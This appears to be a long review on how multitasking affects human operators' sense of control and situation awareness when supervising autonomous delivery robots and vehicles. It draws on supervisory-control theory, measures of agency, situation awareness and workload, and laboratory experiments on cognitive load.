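# How multitasking affects people's sense of control over autonomous robots and vehicles

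## What supervising an autonomous system asks of a person

In supervisory control, a machine acts by itself while a person sets its goals, watches it and steps in when needed. Airline pilots work this way with an autopilot, control-room staff with a power station, and drivers with a car that steers itself on the motorway. Many supervisors also do another task at the same time or watch several machines at once. This extra load can change how much control they feel they have and how well they know what the machines are doing, though not necessarily together.

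Woowa Brothers, the company behind the delivery platform Baemin, has run delivery robots around one of its stores in Seoul's Gangnam District since February 2025. According to company figures reported by Lee (2026) in *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help*, more than 20 robots drive over 7,000 kilometres a month by themselves, and people intervene on only 0.8 percent of the distance. One remote operator can oversee more than 20 robots, up from two or three at the start. Researchers call the number of robots that one person can manage effectively the fan-out. Operators once had to watch every robot continuously, but the monitoring system now gives them a specific task only when a robot needs help.

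The operator may still be interrupted about as often as before. Interventions per delivery have fallen to about one-eighth of their initial level, but each operator now supervises roughly seven to ten times as many robots. If each robot makes as many deliveries an hour as it did at first, these changes roughly cancel out. But each alert now concerns one robot among twenty, and the operator probably wasn't watching it. Suppose the operator also answers customers' messages in a second window. Lee mentions no such duty, but an employer could easily add it for an operator who sits waiting for alerts.

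### Levels of automation

In *Automation*, the MIT engineer Thomas Sheridan divides a supervisor's work into six functions: planning, programming the machine, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening if necessary, and learning from experience. A person need not do all six. In Seoul, software does some of the learning by updating the navigation maps with data the robots collect on their rounds, and the remote operator mainly diagnoses problems and intervenes.

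The level of automation is how much of the noticing, deciding and acting the machine does without the person. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely operated underwater vehicles, set out a ten-step scale that became the standard starting point. At the bottom, the person does everything. Around the middle, the computer suggests an action and carries it out if the person approves. One step higher, the person has a limited time to veto the action before the computer carries it out. Higher still, the computer acts and then informs the person, and at the top it acts without regard to the person.

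Because a single number is too coarse for most real systems, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, rate the level of automation separately for four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A delivery robot on an open pavement may be highly automated in all four. In front of a building site, the same robot might still gather images and drive, but wait for the operator to choose the way round. The operator's share of the work can therefore change within seconds, at a moment the operator did not choose.

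### What is left for the person

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that a person whose machine does 99 percent of the work still has a hard job, with examples from the process plants and aircraft cockpits of the time. Designers who regard the operator as unreliable try to replace the operator, but they still leave the operator with whatever they could not work out how to automate. This can be an arbitrary collection of tasks for which nobody has planned any support.

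*Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026), a field study of delivery robots, describes the work people did to support them. Field operators quietly followed the supposedly autonomous robots along their routes and photographed the dashboards to record performance. Store staff acknowledged arrival alerts, entered preparation times, loaded the food, and worked out what to do when an order did not fit.

Bainbridge found that automation leaves the control-room operator with two main duties: monitoring the system, and taking over (or calling someone more experienced) when it fails. She thought people were badly placed to do either.

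Monitoring is hard because very little happens. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments from around 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not effectively watch a source that rarely changed for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. More fundamentally, if the computer decides faster than a person can and takes more factors into account, the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

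Taking over is harder still. Manual skills fade without practice, so a former expert may be close to a beginner after a long spell of monitoring. The person also lacks knowledge of the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must take over at once has no time to do this. Since a take-over usually means that something has already gone wrong, the person ought to be more skilled and less loaded than average at that moment.

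Alert-driven work like that in Seoul deals with the vigilance problem as Bainbridge recommended, by using an automatic alarm. *Attune* (Zhou, Hong and Porfirio, 2026) describes this "manage-by-exception" arrangement and continuous monitoring as the two ways operators now work with robot fleets. But an operator who responds to alerts hasn't been following the situation before each problem arises, which makes the take-over problem worse. Bainbridge also asked who would notice when the alarm itself was not working, and that question still matters. In March 2026 a Serve Robotics delivery robot drove through the glass of a Chicago bus shelter. The company's chief executive said that three sensors had failed simultaneously, according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026). An alert that depended on those sensors would probably not have sounded.

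### Situation awareness and being out of the loop

In such moments the operator lacks situation awareness, which means noticing what is happening, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next. These are the three levels of the model Mica Endsley set out in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995). At level 1 the Seoul operator sees that one robot has stopped. At level 2 the operator understands that scaffolding blocks the pavement and that the robot is looking for a gap. At level 3 the operator foresees that the only gap will lead the robot into the road, and that it will be there in ten seconds. Endsley treats attention and working memory as critical limits on situation awareness, and a second task matters so much because it draws on both.

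A person is "out of the loop" when the machine has taken over so much of the task that the person can no longer step back in promptly and well. Endsley tested this in another 1995 study, in which an expert system (a rule-based program) helped people with a navigation task and then failed. People with low situation awareness took longer to decide what to do after the failure. The amount of awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept, and they probably lost it because they had shifted from actively processing information to passively receiving it. Displaying the information on a screen is therefore not enough to keep people aware of the situation. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) examined a possible remedy, intermediate levels of automation that keep the person involved in a changing task.

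A July 2021 presentation hosted by the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, uses Endsley's levels to describe how automation can impair supervision. With more automation, people look less at the underlying process and miss the failure, which is a loss at level 1. Or they see the failure but don't understand what the automation is doing, so they intervene wrongly, too late or not at all, which is a loss at level 2. A louder alarm might help people notice a failure, but it would do little for someone who is already looking at the right screen and misreads it.

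### Control, awareness, workload and trust

People often run these notions together, and much confusion in this area comes from measuring one and drawing conclusions about another.

Perceived control is how much a person feels they determine what a system does. Psychologists call it the sense of control and usually treat it as one part of the sense of agency, the experience of causing an action and its effects. Actual control is how much the person's decisions and inputs change what the system does. If the radio link to one Seoul robot drops while the robot crosses an empty square, the operator loses actual control of it but feels as much in control as before, because they had no reason to send it a command. By contrast, if a software update adds a short tone to confirm each command, the operator may well feel more in control, even though the robots respond no better.

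An operator's situation awareness can drop while their actual control stays the same. When an operator spends a minute on a customer's long complaint, every stop button still works, but the operator could not say which robot needs stopping. Something similar seems to explain a second Chicago crash, two days after the first. According to a Coco Robotics vice president quoted by GRASP Lab, dull light made the glass of a bus shelter hard for the robot's sensors to detect, and a remote operator chose to avoid a post by steering through the shelter. The operator controlled exactly where the robot went but apparently did not know there was glass in the way.

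Workload is the mental effort that a task demands. If the number of messages doubles, the operator may work harder and still glance at the robots as often as before, so workload rises but awareness holds up, at least for a while. This is one reason researchers measure the two separately, for example with rating scales for effort and mid-task questions for awareness. More effort is not always bad. *Automation and Human Factors*, design guidance from the World Road Association (PIARC), warns against automating so much that the user gets bored, and recommends that users always have something to think about without having to multitask. This is hard to arrange when the job consists of waiting for alerts.

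Trust is a person's willingness to rely on the machine. Sheridan lists reliability, familiarity and understandability among its components. News of the Chicago crashes might lower the Seoul operator's trust overnight, even though the robots in Seoul and their controls worked as before. Trust also differs from feeling in control, since train passengers trust the driver without feeling that they are driving.

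### Doing several things at once

Multitasking can be concurrent or serial. In concurrent multitasking, a person does tasks at the same moment, such as listening to a colleague while steering a robot around a barrier. In serial multitasking, the person switches between tasks that all keep running, such as answering messages between glances at the robots. Watching several robots is also mostly serial, because the eyes can examine only one video feed closely at a time. Zhou and colleagues list four influences on where a supervisor's attention goes next: how conspicuous a feed is, how likely something is to happen there, how much it matters, and how much effort the shift takes. A conspicuous but harmless movement can therefore draw the operator's attention away from a robot that needs watching.

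In laboratory studies of task switching, people typically respond more slowly and make more errors just after changing tasks than when repeating one. Time to prepare reduces this effect but often does not eliminate it. The delay in these experiments is usually a fraction of a second, but a person supervising robots is likely to lose more time. Unlike most laboratory tasks, which pause until the participant responds, robots keep moving while the operator attends to something else. The operator then has to work out where each robot is, what it was about to do, and whether anything has changed.

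The kind of task matters as well as the number. Christopher Wickens, one of the co-authors of the 2000 model of automation levels, developed multiple resource theory to explain why some pairs of tasks interfere much more than others. On this theory people have no single pool of attention. They have several partly separate resources, which differ along these lines:

- seeing or hearing
- spatial or verbal material
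- perceiving and thinking, or responding
- within vision, the detailed focal vision used for reading, or the ambient vision used for sensing movement and orientation

Two tasks interfere more when both are demanding and when they need the same resources. Reading a message and inspecting a video feed both need focal vision, and the operator cannot look at both windows at once. If a computer reads the message aloud, the operator can keep watching the robot while listening. This helps only partly, because understanding a message and judging a traffic situation both still take thought. A spoken question about which side street to use would also interfere with supervising the robot, because both require spatial thinking. A sudden voice can also interrupt a visual task.

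### Two opposing expectations

It is fairly clear why load should harm situation awareness, but much less clear how it should affect perceived control. Load could plausibly either increase or decrease it.

Multitasking may lower people's sense of control because they can no longer follow the machine. To feel that they determine what a robot does, people have to know what it is doing and connect that with their own decisions, and they do this less well when they are busy. Two older observations are consistent with this explanation. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where the operators switched the process to manual at night unless management was present, so working automation was evidently not enough for them. She also quoted an earlier researcher's remark that people let a computer assign the work when loads were light, but overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. However, neither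 is a measure of felt control, and operators might override a computer because they distrust it or want to protect their skills and standing.

The other answer is that load doesn't reduce people's sense of control, because they judge control by results. If the orders arrive, the operator feels in charge, even if no one was watching. Bainbridge summarised a preliminary 1979 study that lends this some support. Operators of highly controllable processes reported a greater sense of achievement. Controllability was also associated with lower stress and workload, whether the process was controlled manually or by adequate automation. However, these were correlations across workplaces, and a sense of achievement is not quite the same as a sense of control.

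An experiment can separate these accounts by adding a second task while holding the robots' performance constant. If busy operators still report less control, then following what the machine is doing affects the sense of control independently of the results. If the ratings change only when the robots do better or worse, people are judging their control by the outcome. The second result would be more worrying for safety, because an operator supervising twenty robots while doing other work would still feel in control until one of them needed help.

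## How perceived control and situation awareness are measured

Felt control is harder to measure than situation awareness or workload. Researchers can check an operator's answer about which robot had stopped against the simulator's log, but they have no such record of how much control the operator felt.

### Ratings of control

Most researchers measure perceived control by asking participants how much control they felt. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, a review by Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019), includes a typical item, which begins "How much control did you feel that you have" and is answered with a number from 1 to 7. Participants answer after steering something for a while, and the researchers average the ratings for each condition. Some experimenters ask only for a yes or no, or have people sort trials into those they controlled themselves and those that something else controlled.

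People use rating scales differently, but this matters little if every participant rates every condition. A harder problem is that participants notice when an experiment has several conditions and tend to rate them differently, even if they feel equally in control in all of them. Wen and colleagues point out that ratings in many studies fall steadily as the feedback delay increases, although participants still perceive that they are causing the feedback. An operator who has just received a second task might likewise lower their control rating because that seems to be the expected answer.

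Ratings of agency also depend on success. *Comparing Metacognitive Representations of Bodily and External Agency* (Charalampaki, Maurer and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2018 experiment in which people moved a cursor to a target that kept changing colour. They reported more agency when they reached it on the right colour, whether or not the cursor had lagged behind their hand. But in a 2007 experiment where researchers disturbed the cursor or faked some hits, ratings followed the match between hand and cursor more closely than the number of hits. People seem to use both kinds of evidence, in proportions that vary with the task. Studies that can't hold performance constant should therefore at least record it.

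Multi-item scales average several questions, so misreading one affects the score less. In *Cognitive load dissociates explicit and implicit measures of body ownership and agency*, Qu, Ma and Hommel (2021) had people rate four statements about a virtual hand from 1 to 7, including "I can control the virtual hand." More items don't always make a better scale, though. One of the four statements is about whether participants *expect* the virtual hand to copy their own, and a person can expect this even when the hand doesn't do it. Scores can also be too close to the top of the scale to show much increase. When the hand moved without delay, the average was 6.17 out of 7.

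### Intentional binding

Intentional binding is an attempt to measure the sense of agency without mentioning control to participants. *Voluntary action and conscious awareness* (Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras, 2002) found that when people press a key that causes a tone, they perceive the press as later and the tone as earlier than when each happens alone.

The participant watches a clock hand that goes round once every 2.56 seconds. In one block of 40 trials they press a key whenever they like and report where the hand was when they pressed it. In another they hear a tone and report where the hand was then. In two further blocks the key press produces a tone 250 milliseconds later, and they report the time of the press in one block and of the tone in the other. The average errors were:

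| Event | Alone | Press followed by tone | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key press | 6 ms late | 21 ms late | 15 ms later |
| Tone | 15 ms late | 31 ms early | 46 ms earlier |

Based on the errors for each event alone, people should perceive the gap as 250 + 15 − 6 = 259 milliseconds. When the events occurred together, people placed the press at 21 milliseconds and the tone at 250 − 31 = 219, a gap of 198. The binding score is the difference between these gaps, 61 milliseconds, which is also the sum of the shifts in the press and the tone.

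The experiment had only nine participants but included a good control. When a magnetic pulse to the brain made the finger twitch, participants perceived the twitch and the tone as further apart, with the twitch 27 milliseconds earlier and the tone 31 milliseconds later. When the pulse made only a click, the perceived times hardly changed.

In a quicker version, people estimate the gap between the two events. This works for continuous tasks such as steering, but it can't show which event shifted.

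Both versions are noisy and need many trials, so neither can show how much in control an operator felt at a particular moment. They may also be poor measures of an individual operator's sense of control. According to the conference abstract *Intentional binding: unintentional artifact?*, 15 of 35 people in one dataset and 11 of 20 in another had average shifts in the wrong direction for either the action or the outcome.

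Binding also fades with delay. In a second experiment by Haggard and colleagues, the tone's shift fell from 97 to 11 milliseconds as the delay before the tone rose from 250 to 650 milliseconds. Limerick, Coyle and Moore (2014), in *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions*, recommended the measure for work with computers, where most responses come within a second, but warned that it may not suit slower tasks. A delivery robot, for example, takes several seconds to go round a building site. A researcher could make the interface beep at each command and measure binding to the beep, but this would test the operator's sense of agency over the beep, not the robot.

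### Agency or only causation?

People can watch a hand press a button and see that the press causes a tone without pressing anything themselves. If intentional binding (the perceived shortening of the time between an action and its effect) is just as strong then as when they press the button, it measures perceived causation and not agency.

In *Intentional binding without intentional action*, Suzuki, Lush and colleagues (2019) used virtual reality to test whether intentional binding requires an intentional action. Participants pressed a button, watched a virtual hand press it, or saw the button move by itself. Binding was about as strong when they watched the virtual hand as when they pressed the button themselves, although participants in a follow-up reported more agency over their own presses.

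Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, suspected that mixing the intervals had hidden a difference, because people who are unsure of a duration guess towards the average of recent ones. They therefore presented each interval in its own block. Their 26 participants estimated intervals averaging 467 milliseconds as 271 when they pressed the button, 335 when they watched a hand press it and 308 when it moved by itself. This supports the intention account, since people's own presses shortened the perceived gap most, and seeing a hand press the button didn't shorten it any more than seeing the button move by itself. However, Wiesing and Zimmermann still couldn't reproduce the original result when they went back to mixed intervals, so the mixing doesn't seem to explain the disagreement.

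Later work hasn't settled the matter. In *No evidence in favor of the existence of “intentional” binding*, Kong, Aberkane and colleagues (2024) found binding when people moved, but attribute it to how people combine sensory signals and predict timing. Mariano et al. (2026) had people switch on a virtual lightbulb with active or passive hand movements. When the virtual hands stayed still, the usual binding did not appear, but people rated their agency higher for active movements.

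Attention is a bigger worry for multitasking research than either theory. In *Distracted to a fault*, Schwarz and Weller (2022) noted that the standard procedure compares one event alone with two events together, and that the second event may distract people from the one they are timing. They had people time a single key press or tone while also remembering a colour that briefly appeared on the clock hand. The colour change had nothing to do with agency, but it shifted the judged time of key presses by 19 milliseconds, compared with 12 in the usual procedure, and of tones by 48 milliseconds, compared with 77. People placed the event earlier when the colour changed before it and later when the colour changed after it. In a multitasking experiment, an incoming message could have the same effect, raising or lowering the binding score without changing the operator's sense of agency.

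*Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency in embodied joint action* (2026) found that binding reflected agency when two people acted together but not when a person acted with a computer. This is another reason for caution in using binding to measure agency with robots.

### Ratings and binding under load

Mental load does not affect agency ratings and binding in the same way, which suggests that they measure different things. In one earlier experiment, a heavy memory load lowered agency ratings but did not change binding, while in another it reduced binding.

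Qu and colleagues used both measures in one virtual-hand experiment. Their 42 participants memorised two or eight letters. Wearing a data glove, they then moved their hand for 30 seconds while watching a virtual hand that followed either immediately or three seconds late. Next they pressed a key, heard a tone up to a second later and reported where a clock pointer had been when the tone sounded. Finally they said whether a given letter had been in the list. The binding score was the percentage by which they underestimated the gap between the keypress and the tone, minus the same percentage from a baseline test.

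The extra letters made the memory task harder, reducing accuracy from 95 to 76 percent. Binding also fell, from 4.7 to 2.9 percent, but average agency ratings hardly changed. People always reported more control over the hand when it responded promptly than when it was late, and this difference was larger when they had eight letters to remember. The proposed explanation is that people with a full memory rely less on general expectations about their own body and more on what they see.

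Binding was about the same for both hands, despite the three-second lag. The real key press triggered the tone in both conditions, so people's control over the tone never changed. The result is therefore weaker evidence against binding as a measure of agency than it first appears.

Qu and colleagues suggest that binding may have fallen because remembering eight letters made it harder to remember the clock position people had to report, not because their sense of agency weakened. Both load effects were also only just statistically significant. Binding is therefore a poor sole measure of felt control in multitasking experiments.

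### Detecting which object one controls

Another approach is to ask people a question that has a right answer. *Metacognition bridges experiences and beliefs in sense of agency* (Veillette, Ho and Nusbaum, 2024) used a task in which two dots move around a screen and the participant's mouse slightly influences one of them. After four seconds, the participant picks the dot they think they influenced and rates their confidence. The program weakens the influence after correct answers and strengthens it after mistakes, until the participant is right 75 percent of the time. The score is the share of the dot's movement that the participant controls at that point. The average was about 2 percent, so people can detect even very slight control.

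Charalampaki and colleagues used a similar choice task with 40 people playing a partly virtual ball-throwing game. Participants threw twice, saw one throw altered on screen, then chose which throw they had controlled more and rated their confidence.

Participants cannot improve such a score by giving the answers they think researchers want. But the test measures how well people *detect* control, not how much control they feel. An operator might easily identify the robot that responds to the joystick, yet feel that it hardly responds. The score also depends on effort, since someone who barely moves the mouse gets little evidence of what they control. If scores got worse during a second task, people might simply have been watching the dots less closely.

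### Momentary feelings and lasting beliefs

All these measures concern a particular action or a few minutes of work. Trait scales ask about lasting beliefs or wishes, and a participant usually fills them in once, away from the task:

- The Sense of Agency Scale has 13 items about how far people generally feel in charge of their actions. Scores taken two months apart correlate at 0.74 to 0.78.
- Locus of control is the belief that what happens to a person depends on their own actions, as opposed to luck or powerful others. Julian Rotter's 1966 scale has people choose between pairs of statements.
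- Desire for control is how much a person wants to be in charge. Burger and Cooper published the usual 20-item questionnaire in 1979.

A person can want control badly, believe they generally have it, and feel that they have none over the robot in front of them.

Little evidence links traits to momentary measures. In Veillette and colleagues' sample of 195 people, those who were worse at detecting control reported somewhat more negative beliefs about their agency, but the correlation was only 0.19. Binding showed no clear relation to these beliefs, though a weak one remains possible. A trait score may help explain why the same robot suits one operator and annoys another, but it doesn't measure how either felt during the task.

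### Situation awareness

Situation awareness is easier to check than perceived control, because questions about the situation have correct answers. In Endsley's method, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the experimenter freezes a simulation at moments participants can't predict, blanks the screens and asks questions at each of her three levels. The Seoul operator might have to say which robots are standing still, why one of them has stopped, and which will need help within the next minute. The experimenter then compares the answers with the simulator's record. An operator who gets 9 of 12 questions right scores 75 percent overall, but many researchers report a separate score for each level.

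SAGAT is largely limited to simulators because real traffic cannot be paused. The pauses may also disrupt the work, and people who expect questions may memorise things they would normally ignore. A more fundamental problem is that the screen is blank during the questions, so people must answer from memory. An operator who knows exactly where to look up a robot's battery level but has not memorised it will get the question wrong.

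Francis Durso and colleagues designed the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) to address this objection. The task keeps running and the displays stay visible while the operator is questioned. A signal tells the operator that a question is waiting, and the operator accepts the question when ready, then answers it. The time to accept indicates workload, and the time to answer correctly indicates awareness, because someone who already knows the answer or where to find it responds faster. However, each question adds another task. A question about a robot can also draw the operator's attention to a problem they had missed, which improves the awareness the experimenter wants to measure.

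The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) needs no simulator record. After the task, people rate ten aspects of it from 1 to 7. Three concern the demands on attention (D), four the attention they had available (S, for supply) and three their understanding (U). The score is

SA = U − (D − S)

and can range from −14 to 46.

Suppose two operators have just supervised the same twenty robots. One missed the scaffolding and had a quiet shift. This operator's ratings total 18 for understanding, 9 for demand and 20 for supply, giving a score of 18 − (9 − 20) = 29. The other saw the scaffolding, realised that three robots were heading for it and found the shift confusing. This operator knew more but scores lower, with ratings of 13 for understanding, 17 for demand and 20 for supply giving 13 − (17 − 20) = 16.

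People can't rate their knowledge of things they never noticed, so a self-rating can come close to measuring confidence rather than awareness. Confidence is still useful to measure, since a confident operator may be slow to check. The SART formula also subtracts demand, so if a second task makes the work feel more demanding, the score falls even if the operator knows just as much as before. A finding of higher workload and lower awareness based on SART alone is therefore little evidence that awareness fell.

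Researchers can also infer awareness from behaviour. *Common Metrics for Human-Robot Interaction*, a 2004 proposal by Fong, Kaber and colleagues, recommends timing how long an operator takes to intervene after a robot asks for help. It divides this time into four parts: delivering the request, noticing it, working out the situation and a plan, and carrying out the plan. The division matters because both a slow radio link and a distracted operator lengthen the total, and researchers can learn much about the operator's mind only from the middle two parts.

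### Workload

The standard workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). People rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration from 0 to 100, with poor performance counting as high load. The "raw" score is the average of the six ratings, so someone who gives 80, 10, 70, 40, 75 and 55 scores 55. In the original version, people also compare all 15 pairs of scales and choose which one in each pair mattered more. If the same person chooses mental demand five times, time pressure four times, effort three times, performance twice, frustration once and physical demand never, the weighted score is 69. Scores from different studies are therefore comparable only if the researchers calculated them in the same way.

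People give ratings after the event, and those ratings average over it. With the secondary-task method, researchers try to measure load while it occurs. They add a simple task, tell people to prioritize the main one, and treat worse performance on the added task as a sign that the main one is using up attention. Practice, multitasking skill, and the kind of task all affect the result. According to multiple resource theory, performance on a spoken task might not drop even when the visual load is heavy. A second task can also create load, as the letters did in the virtual-hand experiment, and results are hard to interpret when the same task is used both to create load and to measure it.

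Different workload measures can disagree within a single experiment. Pan, Eden and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Shared Control on Cognitive Load and Trust in Teleoperated Trajectory Tracking*, had 24 people steer a robot arm in the next room along a ten-second path while tapping a rhythm from memory. The computer blended the person's input with the robot's own:

commanded position = γ × robot's position + (1 − γ) × person's position

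If the path was at a height of 10 centimetres and the person steered to 14, the arm went to 13.2 when γ was 0.2 and to 10.8 when γ was 0.8. The main analysis compared these two levels of γ.

With more autonomy, people rated their load on the NASA-TLX clearly lower, but neither their tapping nor a pupil-based index of load clearly improved. The lower ratings may partly reflect better tracking, as the average error fell from 2.2 to 0.8 centimetres and a task that goes well may feel easier. Some participants also said that high autonomy made accurate tracking "more manageable and interesting", so perhaps they used the attention they saved to track more accurately.

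The tapping result is weaker evidence than it looks. Average error on the short intervals fell from 7.5 to 5.5 percent, but individuals varied so much that the drop could be due to chance. Reliably detecting an effect of that size would have taken around 170 people. The pupil index, by contrast, showed practically no difference. Pan and colleagues leave open which measure is most accurate, which seems right.

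Participants also rated how autonomous the robot felt, but not how much control they felt they had. The experiment therefore can't show how far their perceived control fell as their share of the command dropped from 80 to 20 percent.

### Experimental designs and sample sizes

Most of these experiments use a within-subject design, in which every participant does the task under both low and high load. This removes stable differences between people, such as a habit of giving high ratings, but the effects of practice or tiredness can then be mistaken for an effect of load. To prevent this, researchers counterbalance the order of conditions, as Pan and colleagues did by having half their participants go from low to high autonomy and the other half from high to low. Ideally, researchers also check that the manipulation worked, as they did with memory scores in the virtual-hand study.

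Many laboratories create the multitasking load with the Multi-Attribute Task Battery (MATB), a simplified cockpit on a computer screen that NASA published in 1992 and later revised. Participants watch gauges for faults, keep a drifting cursor centred with a joystick, answer radio messages for their own call sign, and pump fuel between tanks to keep the levels steady. The experimenter can speed up the events, remove tasks or automate the cursor task, and the software records every response. Participants need no flying experience, so students can take part. However, the battery contains no robots, and letting the tanks run dry has no harmful consequences. Driving and drone simulators are more like the real work, but they take longer to learn and are harder to compare with one another.

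Sample sizes tend to be small. Pan and colleagues chose 24 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. In a simple comparison of two conditions, 24 people give that chance only if the average difference is about 0.6 times the standard deviation of the differences across people. Schwarz and Weller wanted a 90 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.5 and calculated that they needed at least 51 people, including a margin for dropouts. Detecting a difference of 0.2, which could still matter to a company with hundreds of operators, takes about 200 people. When a study of 24 people finds no clear effect, it was therefore often too small to tell whether there is one.

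Studies of who copes better with load need even larger samples because they compare different people. A researcher needs about 64 people in each group to detect a difference of 0.5 between good and poor multitaskers. Detecting a correlation of 0.2 between a trait and felt control takes about 194 participants, almost exactly the number Veillette and colleagues had.

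## How mental load changes the feeling of control over a single task

An operator steering one delivery robot around a building site can judge their control by whether the robot turns when they tell it to, or by whether it gets past the scaffolding. Psychologists have a theory about each kind of judgement, and a second task should interfere more with judging the robot's response to commands than with judging the outcome.

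### Comparing and inferring

The comparator model, described in *Working Memory as a Candidate Mechanism Linking Aging and the Sense of Agency* (Nezu, Fujino and colleagues, 2026), explains the first judgement. In this model, the brain keeps a copy of each command it sends to the muscles and uses the copy to predict what the person will see, hear and feel. It then compares this prediction with what the person actually senses. If the two match, the person feels that they caused the event, and the larger the mismatch, the weaker the feeling.

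The model explains why delayed or distorted feedback lowers agency ratings. It also fits the fact that people can hardly tickle themselves, since sensations feel weaker when the brain has predicted them. But it can't be the whole explanation. In experiments by the psychologist Daniel Wegner, people reported some agency over another person's arm movements after receiving cues that matched those movements. They had sent no command to those arms, so they had no prediction to compare. Wegner argued that people infer their agency when a thought comes before an event, fits it, and the event has no other obvious cause.

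A similar idea, performance-based inference, is that people who reach their goal conclude they were in control. In an experiment reported in *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action* (Wen, Yamashita and Asama, 2015), people felt more in control of a dot when a computer improved their performance by ignoring their wrong commands.

Many researchers now think that people combine both kinds of evidence and give more weight to whichever is more reliable. In its simplest form, this "cue integration" is a weighted average:

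felt control = w × comparison + (1 − w) × result

Here w is the reliability of the comparison divided by the summed reliability of both cues. Suppose the comparison alone would lead the operator to rate their control at 5 out of 9, and the result alone at 8. If both cues are equally reliable, the rating is 6.5. If a second task halves the reliability of the comparison, w falls from 1/2 to 1/3 and the rating rises to 7. If things are going badly and the result alone would lead to a rating of 2, the same load lowers the rating from 3.5 to 3. On this account, load can raise or lower felt control, because it moves the rating towards the one the operator would give from the result alone.

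### Why load should harm the comparison more

Comparing takes several steps, and each one probably needs working memory, the limited store in which people hold and update information for the task at hand. The operator has to:

1. form a prediction of how the robot should turn, and hold it until the robot responds
2. match each response to the right command, while already giving the next one
3. remember how well the last few responses matched, in order to judge the whole stretch

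Inferring control from success takes much less attention than comparing commands with their results. An operator can see at a glance whether the robot has passed the scaffolding, without having kept track of any single command. Psychologists call a process "controlled" if it needs attention and "automatic" if it doesn't. If the comparison is controlled and the inference is automatic, mental load should lower felt control when people have only the comparison to go on, but have little effect when they can see that they are succeeding. If both need attention, load should lower felt control in either case.

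### Holding letters or digits in memory

In *Preoccupied minds feel less control*, Hon, Poh and Soon (2013) had 24 students remember two or six consonants while they pressed an arrow key and saw a dot move. Students gave lower agency ratings when they had to remember six. Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2016) point out in *Divided Attention and Processes Underlying Sense of Agency* that this happened only when the dot's movement was consistent with the key press and followed within 100 milliseconds.

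Wen and colleagues then tested both kinds of judgement in one experiment. In each trial, the eighteen participants memorised three or seven digits and steered a dot for ten seconds. The dot moved at a constant speed, and each press of the left or right key turned it by 20 degrees after a delay of 100, 400 or 700 milliseconds. In half the trials, people steered wherever they liked. In the other half, they had to get the dot into a small square as quickly as possible and bring it back whenever it left. The dot turned red while it was inside the square. People then rated how much control they had over the dot, from 1 to 9, and typed in the digits. Each person completed 120 trials, ten for every combination of load, delay and goal.

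The seven-digit list was harder than the three-digit list, with accuracy falling from 97 to 84 percent. Without a goal, average control ratings fell from 5.87 with three digits to 5.49 with seven. With a goal, load had no effect, as the published averages imply ratings of about 5.39 with three digits and 5.37 with seven.

This experiment comes close to separating the two expectations about load, because the second task got harder while performance stayed about the same. People got the dot into the square about as often with seven digits as with three, and they felt equally in control, as one would expect if they were judging by results. When they had no set goal, load lowered their ratings of control. So each expectation seems to be right under different conditions.

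The drop was small, though, at 0.38 points on a scale that spans eight. Across all trials, ratings fell more than seven times as much between the shortest delay and the longest, from 6.91 to 3.97. A slow radio link would probably reduce an operator's sense of control far more than having to remember a number. The comparison was between a light load and a heavier one, so it doesn't measure how much sense of control people lose when they go from no second task to having one.

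People didn't feel more in control overall when they had a goal. Their average rating was 5.38 with a goal and 5.68 without one, perhaps because a goal gave them something to fail at. Even with the shortest delay, they reached the square only about 1.5 times per trial, and with the longest, about once every two trials.

### How well the explanation holds up

People remembered the digits equally well with and without a goal, so Wen and colleagues reject the explanation that people with a goal paid more attention to the dot and less to the digits. They conclude that comparing needs attention and that inferring from performance is automatic. This conclusion is less secure, because people with a goal could still see the dot respond to their key presses and so could still compare. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that isolating the inference would require hiding the dot and telling people only how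 well they were doing.

In their statistical model of the ratings, the direct effect of delay was −0.77 without a goal and −0.58 with one. If delay affects ratings mainly through the comparison, people with a goal were still relying on it about three-quarters as much as people without one. Load should then have kept much of its effect too, but that effect practically vanished. Part of the "direct" effect of delay may have reflected aspects of performance that the count of arrivals doesn't capture. For example, someone whose dot keeps circling the square can see that it's going badly.

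The results on delay also fit poorly with the idea that load makes people lose hold of their predictions. If it did, load should reduce the feeling of control most when the response comes late, because people then have to hold the prediction longest. Hon and colleagues found the reverse, and concluded that load mainly disrupts *forming* the prediction. Wen and colleagues found no clear sign that the effect of load depended on delay. They suggest that their task was more demanding, since people gave many commands over ten seconds and had to compare each with continuous feedback, whereas Hon's students judged a single movement.

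### Continuous steering and feedback on performance

*Cognitive load decreases the sense of agency during continuous action* (Dewey, 2023) likewise found that load lowered people's sense of control while they were steering. According to *Am I in control?* (Giersiepen, Heinrich and colleagues, 2025), Dewey also found that accurate performance feedback affected the sense of control more than inaccurate feedback did, and that the influence of feedback did not depend on how reliable the sensory evidence of control was.

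Giersiepen and colleagues studied the same combination of cues without adding a second task. Fifty people in Munich took part, and the analysis included 48. Each person steered a spaceship along a winding path 240 times, for about five seconds each time. In half the blocks the computer added a little random noise to their key presses, and in the other half it added four times as much. After each run, participants saw that they had won four cents or lost two, or they saw a neutral grey circle. They then rated their control over the steering from 1 to 7. The researchers told them that the money depended on their steering, but the computer gave equal numbers of wins and losses regardless. The researchers did not check whether participants believed this.

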